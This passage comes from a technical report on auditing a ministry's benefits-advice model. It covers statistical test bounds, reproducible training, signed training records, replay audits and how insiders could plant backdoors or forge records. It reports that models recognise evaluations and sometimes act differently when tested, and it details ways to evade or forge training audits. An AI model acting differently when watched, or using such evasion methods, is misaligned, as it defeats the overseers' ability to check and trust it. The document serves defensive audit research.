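The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If 200,000 people with refused claims use the service in a year, at a rate of 0.1%, 200 of them would not be told about appeals. If the 3,000 tests have to cover all ten clauses equally, each clause gets 300 tests and its bound rises to about 1%.

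The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and fairly sampled from the situations the ministry cares about. An auditor who writes 30 situations and rewords each a hundred times has 3,000 transcripts, but if the model responds the same way to every rewording, they amount to only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. Grading errors also weaken the bound, and a grader that misses half of all violations raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

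Tests in English, however many are run, would not show how the model answers a refused claimant who writes in Polish. Most of Anthropic's test sessions are in English, and the company lists this among its blind spots.

### What the tests miss

Rare behaviour, such as a backdoor triggered by an unusual cue, is the hardest to test for. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of test sessions, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

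Long conversations are a more ordinary gap in testing. OpenAI's prompts are short, and Anthropic has limited coverage of very long sessions. Chan notes that extremely long use can weaken a model's safeguards, and a citizen might spend two weeks completing a disability form with the model's help. The ministry could pay for some tests of that length, but each would cost as much as many short ones.

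Models can also recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators "I think you're testing me", and that similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine a simulated conversation in which a user had become heavily dependent on an early version of Mythos 5.1. The model behaved well, and neither the prompts nor its replies mentioned graders, but the translations described the conversation as a scored exercise. In other transcripts, the translations indicated that the model thought a situation was fake and did the forbidden thing anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's results.

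In 43% of the audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's method linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32% for Opus 5. Citing these figures in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no indication of how behaviour changed, or in which direction. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour, although the model's internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

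A test is easier to disguise as real use if it is a benefits enquiry than if it is a staged coup or a request for malware. The auditor could borrow phrasing from real enquiries, with citizens' permission, and submit the tests through the public website as an ordinary user would. Using the website would also test the same weights and system prompt that citizens get.

The grader can also misread a rule, and it may be biased. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded misconduct slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model was responsible, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The ministry could avoid this bias by using another company's model as the grader. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models with 2,360 prompts, deliberately used each developer's own model as a judge, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by its developer's standards. That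 is a sensible minimum, but a ministry that suspects the developer needs a different judge.

### What a developer should report

Chan proposes that developers report a test result for every behaviour in a specification, or explain why they have none. One system card he examined, for GPT-5.3 Codex, covered destructive actions but didn't clearly include a test of whether the model paused for approval when it should. The report for the ministry could be a ten-row table, which would make a missing test obvious.

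Chan also wants developers to report results regularly after release and to explain each serious violation, covering its severity, the investigation, the remedy and any change to prevent a repeat. Developers would describe how they planned to make the model follow the specification and what they did, including whether a named employee was responsible. Plans change in AI development, but Chan suggests that an unexplained gap between what was planned and what was done may indicate a lack of effort. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, and he expects a government client could see more of it than the public.

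Chan recognises that a developer could misreport its results, and that the table would not reveal a secret loyalty. He also worries that pressure to show adherence could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or omit behaviours they expect to find difficult. The ministry writes its own specification, but the developer will probably comment on the drafts. If the developer persuaded officials to replace clause 3 with "provide helpful information about relevant benefits", the model's score would rise without any change to the model. The ministry should therefore keep running its old tests even if the specification changes.

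### Against the three insiders

The engineer with shares in a claims firm is the easiest of the three to catch. If her conversations have taught the model to recommend the firm in 1% of relevant enquiries, 300 tests of clause 6 have about a 95% chance of catching it. They will probably miss it if the model recommends the firm only to callers from one town who mention a back injury. If she saw the test questions, she could train the model on them, so the auditor should write them after the developer has handed over the weights, and keep them private.

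If the auditor tests the model on the developer's servers, the pipeline team could also recognise the auditor's account, send those questions to a clean copy of the model, and save them for the next round of training. Running the tests on the ministry's own machines prevents the team from switching copies, provided that citizens use the same copy the auditor tested, and makes it much harder to collect the questions. It doesn't undo any training that has already taught the model to behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test.

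Leadership has those options too, and it negotiates the wording of the specification and decides which results to send the ministry. None of the ten clauses covers favouritism towards the governing party, so the ministry could add an eleventh on equal treatment and test it with pairs of questions that differ only in the name of the party. This test can detect favouritism only towards beneficiaries the ministry has thought of, and auditing for unlisted goals needs other methods.

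## Making a training run repeatable

The ministry can't determine from behavioural tests what went into the training. One way to find out is to repeat it. If a second team followed the declared recipe and got exactly the weights the developer delivered, the ministry could accept both the run claim and the weights claim, because that recipe, with nothing added, produces that model. In practice, the second team would almost always get different weights, even if everyone was honest.

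### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

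*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of how the order of addition can change the result in number formats that models use. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the total to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375.

Training involves an enormous number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, divides each sum among many small processors and then adds up the parts. Different GPU models have different numbers of processors, so they divide the work differently. Software libraries also vary the division to suit the amount of data. Even on one chip, memory delays can change which part is ready first. When many chips train one model, they also add up results over a network, in an order that depends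 on the number of chips and how they are connected.

The small differences grow. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran a model twice on the same text, changing one number in the second run by the smallest possible amount. The two runs' probabilities for the words that followed differed 69% to 91% as much as those of two unmodified software systems running the same model.

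An auditor who expects honest runs to differ has to accept any result that is close enough, and a developer who knows the tolerance can try to keep its tampering within that tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues cite several demonstrations that a dishonest trainer can forge records for this kind of scheme. If honest runs match to the last bit, the auditor can compare two digests and leave no tolerance to exploit.

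### Removing the differences

The remedy that adds the least overhead is to fix all the random numbers used in training. Training software uses them to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and it generates them from a starting number called a seed. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of the company's chips, describes fixing the seed as adding little overhead and treats bit-for-bit equality as a separate goal.

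A seed isn't enough to repeat a training run if the second team has different machines. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs each produce a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed, and that changing the number of chips usually changes the order of the training data. They therefore computed each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, and put all the training text in a single order before dividing it among the chips.

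The next step is to use deterministic kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and a deterministic one always adds numbers in the same order. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much these kernels slow training for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Each training step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. Most of the delay came from calculating the adjustments to the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another.

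Those figures leave out tensor parallelism, in which developers split each matrix across several chips because a model's layers are too big for one. Often each chip computes only part of every sum, and the chips must add their parts together at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast way to do this addition within a server didn't keep a fixed order for messages above 128 megabytes. The two deterministic alternatives reduced communication speed by 64% and 89%. The researchers estimate that the better one could add 6% to 10% to the time for a training step, or much less if the chips can calculate while they communicate, but they haven't measured it on a full run. They propose writing a special routine for the purpose.

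Different types of GPU can produce different results even with deterministic kernels. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues removed most of these discrepancies by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Occasionally, a value still falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, the trainer and auditor got identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to store about 20 megabytes of log per step for a very small language model.

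A dishonest trainer could choose which way to round each borderline value. With n such values, it could pick from 2ⁿ slightly different models, all trained on the correct data. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, though they leave a full analysis to later work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by rewriting the operations. Its library, RepOps, lets a GPU calculate the entries of a matrix in any order but makes it add the terms of each entry one after another. The 2025 version worked on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, extended it to a cluster of 48 GPUs and made Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors give the same results. This meant limiting every machine to what the least capable one can do. For example, Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero,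 so RepOps makes the others do the same.

| Method | Largest model trained | Where results match | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | Same hardware and settings | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | Three Nvidia GPU types | 20% to 40%, and 30% to 70% for the auditor |
| RepOps, one GPU (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion (8 billion for fine-tuning) | Different Nvidia GPUs | 67% to 374% for the 1-billion model |
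| RepOps, 48 GPUs (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.6 billion | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | About 400% |

If the ministry's auditor can rent the same chips as the developer and set them up the same way, repeatability may add a few per cent to the cost of training. If the auditor has to use whatever chips are available, it may cost several times as much as the original training.

Developers also have their own reason to want repeatable runs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, University of Michigan and ByteDance) compares training runs bit for bit to find bugs and hardware glitches that might otherwise surface only much later. A developer with such tools has already done some of the work an auditor would need.

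### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest phase to repeat because the model writes its own training material. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, the rest of the answer may change too. The grader then scores a different text, and from that point the repeat trains on different data from the original run.

Developers also tend to use two software systems, one for writing answers quickly and another for adjusting the weights. Both calculate the probability of every word, but their results differ slightly because they split up the arithmetic differently. This mismatch can ruin the training as well as the audit. In Zhu and colleagues' test on a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% after the mismatch built up.

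*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts early progress on this problem. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model's answers varied largely because the system handled different numbers of requests at once, which changed how it divided the sums. Its replacement kernels gave identical answers 1,000 times in a row but cut throughput by about 61.5%. Engineers on the SGLang project reduced the throughput loss to about 34% and, with the slime project, made whole reinforcement-learning runs repeatable. vLLM's *Reproducibility* now lists the settings for a bit-for-bit repeatable run, with a script for a half-billion-parameter model.

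Forcing both systems to add in one agreed order slows training more as models get larger, and Zhu and colleagues found that it could reduce throughput by up to 91%. Their system, UniMatch, lets each side choose how to divide the work. Where possible, each chip calculates complete results, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere, the chips convert their numbers to integers before adding them. In the calculator example, that would mean counting in tenths and adding 1,000, 4 and 4, which makes 1,008 in any order if there is room for four digits. Training steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified software, and the model kept improving over 300 steps.

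UniMatch guarantees that the two systems assign identical probabilities to each word. This doesn't guarantee that a second team can repeat the run, because some of the calculations that adjust the weights still depend on how the trainer divides long texts among its chips. The second team would have to copy that arrangement and also make those calculations deterministic.

Repeating the run would also require the same grader. The developer of the benefits model might use a grading model that another company hosts and updates. After the next update, nobody could repeat the run, even if the developer had carefully controlled its own arithmetic. The ministry's contract should require the developer to use a grader whose weights it can keep, or at least to save every answer and score.

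### Repeating the whole run

The simplest use of repeatability is a full re-run. The developer hands over the recipe, a second team follows it from start to finish, and the ministry compares the final digests.

Repeating a frontier model's training run is prohibitively expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs and released in 2024. A repeat would cost about as much again, plus the overhead of deterministic training. Arun and colleagues observe that a customer who had a trusted party with that much computing power could have asked it to do the training in the first place.

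The ministry's own case is easier. If the developer started from a published pre-trained model, the second team could start from it too and repeat only the developer's own training. Fine-tuning on forty thousand sample conversations would probably take a small cluster days at most. However, the re-run wouldn't test the pre-trained model itself, and any backdoor already in it would appear in both copies.

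The second team also has to see the data, code and weights, which the developer may consider its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a similar arrangement between states, in which a verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. They call this "a tall order" for rival governments. A ministry and its contractor may agree on a site more easily.

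### Finding the step where two runs part

If the two final digests differ, the ministry can't tell which team is right. To settle such disputes, Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation, a method cryptographers devised for ordinary programs. The referee needs very little computing power and could be the ministry's auditor.

Suppose both teams recorded a digest of their weights after each of a million steps, and the digests match at the start but differ at the end. To find where the runs diverged, the referee compares the digests for step 500,000. If they match, the runs diverged after that step, and if they differ, the runs diverged at or before it. Either way, half a million steps remain. Each further comparison halves the number remaining, so 20 comparisons are enough to isolate one step, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Both teams began that step with the same weights and finished it with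 different ones, so at least one of them computed it incorrectly.

Taking a digest after every step would slow down the training of a large model, so Arun and colleagues have the teams take them less often at first. In a run of a million steps, each team could record a digest every 10,000 steps. Once the referee has found the first interval with a mismatch, both teams repeat those 10,000 steps and record a digest every 100. They then repeat the first 100 steps with a mismatch and record a digest after each one. Each team repeats 10,100 steps in total, or about 1% of the training.

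The referee could now recompute the disputed step, but for a large model even one step needs expensive hardware. The teams therefore list the operations within the step, with digests of what went into each and what came out, and the referee looks for the first entry where the lists differ. There are three possibilities:

- The teams performed different operations, and the referee checks which one the recipe calls for.
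- They used different inputs. If the developer trained on an undeclared conversation, for example, the referee can see that it isn't in the agreed dataset.
- They used the same inputs and got different outputs, and the referee recomputes that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Both teams have to cooperate. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, a trainer that refuses to open its record by a deadline fails the audit, and the ministry could put the same rule in its contract. An auditor who falsely accuses the developer would also lose, because the search would lead to a step the developer had done correctly.

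The method identifies the correct result if at least one team is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their digests match and no dispute begins. The ministry should therefore choose the second team itself, preferably one that is not a business partner of the developer. Paying two teams at least doubles the cost of training.

Honest teams can also lose a dispute, because chips occasionally make mistakes without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would suffer 100 to 1,000 such faults. A single fault looks the same as a deliberate change, and they list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem. A developer could plausibly blame the hardware for one bad step, but that explanation would be much less plausible for fifty bad steps that all involved conversations about the same claims firm.

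### Projects that publish everything

Some developers release enough for anyone to try repeating the training run. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, come with their weights, training data and recipes. Outsiders can search the data for a company's name, test the published weights, or train a similar model. Donaghy and colleagues ran their own tests on an OLMo 2 checkpoint and reproduced the published scores where the test formats matched.

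They also point out that, because of rounding differences, repeating one of these recipes can't prove that the published model came from the published data. They trained Open-1B to make that proof possible. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and its training took 80,957 steps over about a month. Gensyn published the data, the code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with a tool for repeating any step on an ordinary computer.

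Engineering problems forced the team to restart the run six times from earlier checkpoints, so the digests of the repeated steps could be compared with the originals. But the same team repeated these steps on its own cluster, and the paper doesn't report a complete second run. At the speeds it gives, one GPU of the type Gensyn used would need about two and a half years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn plans for many volunteers to check a few steps each, which would cover the run only if they coordinated well enough to leave no gaps.

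Open-1B is also weaker than OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter version, averaging 25.4 against 31.9 on a standard set of tests. Gensyn attributes this to training Open-1B on a tenth as much text, which it did partly because reproducible training was so slow. Open-1B is only a pre-trained model, and nobody has yet published a run of this kind that includes the later phases of training.

### When the recipe itself is the problem

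A faithful re-run reproduces whatever was in the recipe. The easiest course for the engineer with shares in a claims firm is to put her conversations in the official dataset and get them approved. The second team would then train on them too, so its model would recommend the firm exactly as often as the developer's model, and the digests would match.

Repeatability is more useful against the pipeline team. If the team trained on a secret dataset or delivered a different checkpoint, rerunning the declared training would produce a model that didn't match the delivered one. To avoid a mismatch, the team would have to declare the planted material, and an auditor might then find it.

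The developer's leadership could also order staff to write the bias into the declared data or the grading instructions. Donaghy and colleagues say that replay makes an auditor certain which biases may be present in a model. That claim seems too strong. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and an auditor who knows that a backdoor must be somewhere among them would still have to find the 250 that created it.

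## Signed training records checked by replay

A ministry that can't pay for a second training run can have an auditor repeat a small part of the first. The developer records every training step, signs the record, and hands over its digest before anyone knows which steps the auditor will repeat. Researchers call the record and its checkpoints a training transcript. If the auditor's results match the record, the steps nobody repeated are probably genuine too. The auditor is more likely to detect false steps when there are many of them, and can easily miss a small number.

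### Sealing the record before drawing the steps

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a version for fine-tuning. Before training starts, the developer and its client fix the starting weights, the settings and the dataset by publishing their digests. After each step, the developer adds an entry to the record with digests of the data used and the resulting model state. Each entry also contains the digest of the entry before it, which makes the record a hash chain. Anyone who altered entry 40 would change its digest, which appears in entry 41, and would then have to alter every later entry. When training ends, the developer sends the auditor the final digest, and the auditor confirms receipt.

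The steps to check are chosen only after that. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the choice depends on a random number. A public service issues it after the auditor has confirmed receipt, so neither side can predict or influence it. *SciCheck* (2026), a similar scheme for scientists' training runs, suggests using the next block of a blockchain as the source of randomness. It makes a separate draw after each pass through the data, so the scientist can delete the checkpoints that weren't picked. But if the total number of checks is fixed, anyone who has counted them all knows that the rest of the run won't be checked.

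To replay a step, the auditor loads the state saved before it, trains on the recorded data and compares the results. The saved state has to include the weights, the position in the dataset, the state of the random number generator, and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Saving all this after every step would take too much storage, so the developer saves it at intervals and the auditor repeats the steps in between. The check is strictest if honest replays match to the last bit, which Xia and colleagues achieved for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

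### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose the auditor replays each step with probability p, and k of the recorded steps are false. As with the tests of clause 8, the chance of missing them all is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of detection depends on the number of false steps and the fraction of steps replayed, not on the length of the run. An auditor who replays 1% of the steps has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, whether the run had a thousand steps or a million.

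| False steps | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 88% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At 64 conversations per step, the ministry's 40,000 sample conversations would take 625 steps. If someone secretly trained on 164 undeclared conversations, each in a different step, an auditor who replayed 1% of the steps would have an 81% chance of finding at least one. Packing them into three steps would reduce that chance to 3%.

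### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Checking a transcript by replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* so that the maker of a stolen model could prove that it had done the training. The maker saves checkpoints at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats some of the intervals and accepts the proof if each one ends close enough to the next checkpoint, since rounding usually prevents an exact match. To save work, the verifier can check only the largest updates, on the theory that someone who invents checkpoints will need a large jump somewhere. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training.

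Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that it could take much less. A forger could adjust training examples until they appeared to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included all seven original authors, couldn't get one of these attacks to work and found that another succeeded only if the verifier used loose settings. But they also found forgeries that took less computation and worked across settings. These exploited the tolerance for rounding and the verifier's predictable choice to check the largest updates, which lets a forger steer it towards genuine ones. The group concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works.

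Exact replay leaves no error tolerance to exploit, and choosing what to check at random after the records are sealed makes the choice unpredictable. But all three papers mainly address a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. The pipeline team at the ministry's developer has plenty of computing power and would train a model twice if that helped it hide something.

### Testing what a model has just learned

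In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to show exactly which data produced the weights, and the proof should withstand attacks using any feasible amount of computing power.

Their main new test relies on the fact that, for a short time after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text noticeably better than comparable text it has never seen. If the transcript places a batch of conversations between checkpoints 7 and 8, the improvement should peak at checkpoint 8. An invented checkpoint won't show this pattern. The test only requires running the model on a sample of the data, which takes much less compute than training, so the auditor can apply it to every checkpoint. With 1% of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. Choi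 and colleagues demonstrated the effect on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on models of up to 1 billion parameters. It became clearer as models got larger but seemed to weaken towards the end of training.

The developer must also calculate the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, which makes it harder to invent data to fit a chosen result. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one comma in one conversation would change both, so a forger can't design an example for a particular moment in training.

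These checks revealed checkpoints spliced together from two different runs and data the developer claimed to have used but had left out. Undeclared additions are harder to detect, because an auditor can't test the model's memory of a text she doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more data to one interval, the memory test showed nothing, but the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining that interval exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few intervals would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

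### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move most of the checking onto the developer's own machines and do it while training is under way. Their system has three parties:

- The trainer is the developer's training program, which may be dishonest.
- The prover is a program running alongside it, which writes the record and replays some of the steps.
- The verifier is an outsider, such as the ministry's auditor, who knows the starting state and checks the finished record.

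The trainer and most of the prover may be working together to cheat. Only a small part of the prover, which holds the signing keys and helps decide which steps to replay, has to be trustworthy.

At every training step, the prover records a hash of the data and a sketch of the weights before and after. A sketch is a much smaller set of numbers calculated from the weights. Suppose a row of the model has three weights, 3, 1 and 4, and the sketch multiplies them by 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3 and adds the results to get 5. Changing any one weight changes the total, so a cheat has to alter at least two to keep it at 5, for example by raising the 3 to 4 and lowering the 4 to 3. With 50 such totals, each using different multipliers, the cheat would have to alter at least 51 weights in the row. The sketch is quick enough to calculate at every step, whereas copying all the weights each time would be slow.

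After recording the result of a step, the prover draws a random number to decide whether to replay it. The draw depends on a secret that the trainer doesn't have, so the trainer can't find out in advance which steps won't be replayed and cheat only on those. In a replay, the prover reruns the declared update, compares the new sketch and the whole optimizer state with the recorded ones, and also compares one weight chosen at random. Later, without having to train anything, the auditor checks that the links, signatures and draws are in order and that the delivered weights match the record.

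Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, split across two GPUs, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They tampered with the data by adding, removing or substituting text, and replayed 1% of the training steps. The system almost always detected tampering at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

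The record also lets the auditor check whether a particular passage was in the training data, because the prover stores a hash of every stretch of text of a fixed length. This could help the ministry if it obtained one of the engineer's planted conversations. The check wouldn't find a paraphrase, or a firm's name shorter than the fixed length.

All of this depends on the trusted part of the prover, which runs on a computer the developer controls. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, which means scrambling the program so that the computer's owner can't easily read or alter it. They describe its security as an engineering assumption. As a small test, they asked an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to forge a record using the software. The agent failed after eight hours. They didn't commission a professional security audit. A pipeline team would have far more time than the agent did and could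 also watch the program run. A cryptographic proof that the trusted part ran correctly could replace the obfuscation, but it would be slower.

### Tampering packed into a few steps

In the data experiments, Liu and Sharma spread their tampering evenly through the run, which makes k large. An insider would concentrate the tampering to keep k small, so their theorems' guarantees for small k matter.

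Under the main theorem, a record with k false steps passes with probability at most ε^k, where ε is an upper limit on the chance of missing any one of them. When the prover replays 1% of the steps, ε can't be lower than 0.99. A single false step can therefore pass about 99% of the time, and the theorem has no other term that lowers this probability when k is small.

The guarantee is weaker still if an insider alters only the weights and leaves the sketch unchanged. A replay will then detect the change only if the one weight it compares was altered. If the insider altered a tenth of the weights, the chance of detection would be 0.1%. But such changes may be hard to make useful. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's responses to chosen texts without disturbing its sketch or its ordinary behaviour, and the sketch revealed every attempt they report. This result is encouraging,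 but it comes from an experiment on one small model and is not a proof.

One false step can do a lot of damage. The pipeline team could train a copy of the benefits model for a week on undeclared conversations, then record the resulting weights as the outcome of step 300. Every later step would be an honest continuation from those weights, so replaying those steps would not expose the false one. Liu and Sharma rely on a rule that each run gets a single attempt, and say a cheater would need about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks. That figure holds for a run with about 460 false steps, but a run with only one would probably pass on the first attempt.

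The best additional protection is to look for the jump at step 300. The weights would move unusually far there, which is why Jia and colleagues checked the largest updates. The model would also suddenly lose its memory of the preceding data, which Choi and colleagues could detect. The record in Training Witnesses contains only hashes of the sketches, so the auditor would need full checkpoints from before and after the jump to measure how far the weights moved.

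Xia and colleagues tested how well unusual training steps indicate tampering. They ranked steps by sudden changes in the model's reported error and update size, and concentrated their replays on the highest-ranked. These included 9 of the 15 steps at which they had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of updates, but only 1 of the 15 at which they had skipped an update. Targeting reduced audit time by 67% in one comparison but increased it by 38% in another, where none of the tampered steps ranked highly. The developer also supplies the measures and could smooth them. The auditor should therefore add targeted checks without reducing the number of random ones.

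The ministry can simply replay all 625 steps of its fine-tuning instead of spot-checking them. Spot checks are mainly useful for pre-training, where replaying even 10% of the steps might cost millions.

### Telling tampering from rounding

Training Witnesses replays each step on the machine that first ran it, so rounding differences cause little trouble. An outside auditor may have different chips, which can round differently. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much honest results vary and rejects anything outside that range.

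Before the job starts, the client or someone it appoints runs a few honest intervals of training on several types of GPU. At the end of each interval, they compare the gradients, which indicate which direction each weight should move next. They record the sizes of the differences across all the weights, from smallest to largest, and triple them to set limits with a safety margin. During the audit, an interval fails if its differences exceed these limits at any point in the range. Proof-of-learning uses a single overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights among tiny differences in the rest.

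Su and colleagues tested the boundary on language and image models, using ten types of GPU. Without the safety factor, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. A boundary calibrated on one dataset and applied to another rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, even with the safety factor. It detected every interval in which they had dropped a tenth of the data, reused an old update, altered the inputs or trained at lower precision than declared.

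They also simulated a cheat who knows the boundary and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the boundary allows. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted predictions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The boundary reduced that to zero, even for intervals of 2,000 steps. At that length, the overall distance used in proof-of-learning stopped none of the changes. A simplified form of the memory test from proof-of-training-data also left the success rate at 86%.

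In an example with a million steps, OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation when a five-member committee replays 25 of the 500 intervals. The perfect detection rates apply only to intervals the committee replays. Tampering confined to one interval has a 95% chance of not being replayed, and each interval contains 2,000 steps, which is ample for tampering.

Su and colleagues address this by requiring the developer to pay a deposit, some or all of which is lost if an interval fails, so that cheating is unprofitable on average. This works well against a contractor who skips steps to save on electricity. It is much less suitable against an insider with a political or commercial motive, because the deposit has to outweigh whatever that person stands to gain. If a tampered benefits model were worth $1 million to someone, and the audit had a 5% chance of detecting the tampering, their formula would require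 a deposit of about $21 million, less the fee for the job. The system also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not keep private the data the committee opens.

### Signatures that have to last

A dispute about the benefits model might arise ten years after its training. By then, someone may have learned to forge the kind of signature the developer used, and could produce a false, backdated record that seems genuine.

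The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this a practical concern. They lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a signature made before the announcement isn't safer than one made after it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies have not named the algorithms and will not publish their methods. The ministry therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the signatures on its own records are affected.

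Protecting the records doesn't require knowing when forgery will become practical. The auditor should check each old record now and sign its final digest again under one of NIST's post-quantum standards. A new signature shows only that the record existed when the auditor signed it, so she needs to do this before forgery becomes practical. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued with seven other companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supports the US government's advice that everyone move as soon as possible.

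The signature algorithm may have to be changed more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was affected, but the ministry's contract should allow for replacing the signatures again.

Training Witnesses uses each signing key for one entry and then discards it, so a thief who stole a key in June couldn't use it to alter May's entries. Discarding keys wouldn't help if the signature algorithm itself failed, but a copy of the final digest held by the ministry would, as long as the hash function was still sound. The ministry's auditor could also guard against a failure of the hash function by keeping a full copy of the fine-tuning data, which is small.

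### What each insider could still do

The engineer with shares in a claims firm would have trouble adding conversations after the developer had sealed the dataset, because their hashes wouldn't match any declared data, and the auditor could see this without replaying any training steps. She would do better to add them before the dataset is sealed, as she would against a full re-run. Xia and colleagues explicitly say their method doesn't cover harmful data that the developer has declared. The record would still help an investigator later, because it would show which conversations went into training and when, and the upload log could show who had added them.

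The pipeline team has more options. It could swap the weights in a single step, as described above, or attack the trusted program on its own machines. It could also train several times and submit only the run in which no check exposed the tampering. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt and reject any that the developer abandons. Honest runs crash too, so the ministry would need to count the restarts and ask for an explanation of each one. It should also have its auditor replay the fine-tuning on machines the team doesn't control.

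A developer's executives can keep tampering out of the training record by doing it before the record begins. Liu and Sharma make no claims about the starting weights. They assume that a trainer can't hide much there because the verifier can inspect them. But nobody can reliably find a secret loyalty by looking at billions of numbers. The executives could order staff to build one into the company's own pre-trained model, then have the ministry's fine-tuning done with every step recorded and every replay matching. To prevent that, the ministry would need a record that goes back to the random numbers from which pre-training started, or a starting model from someone with no stake in how it advises citizens.

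## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

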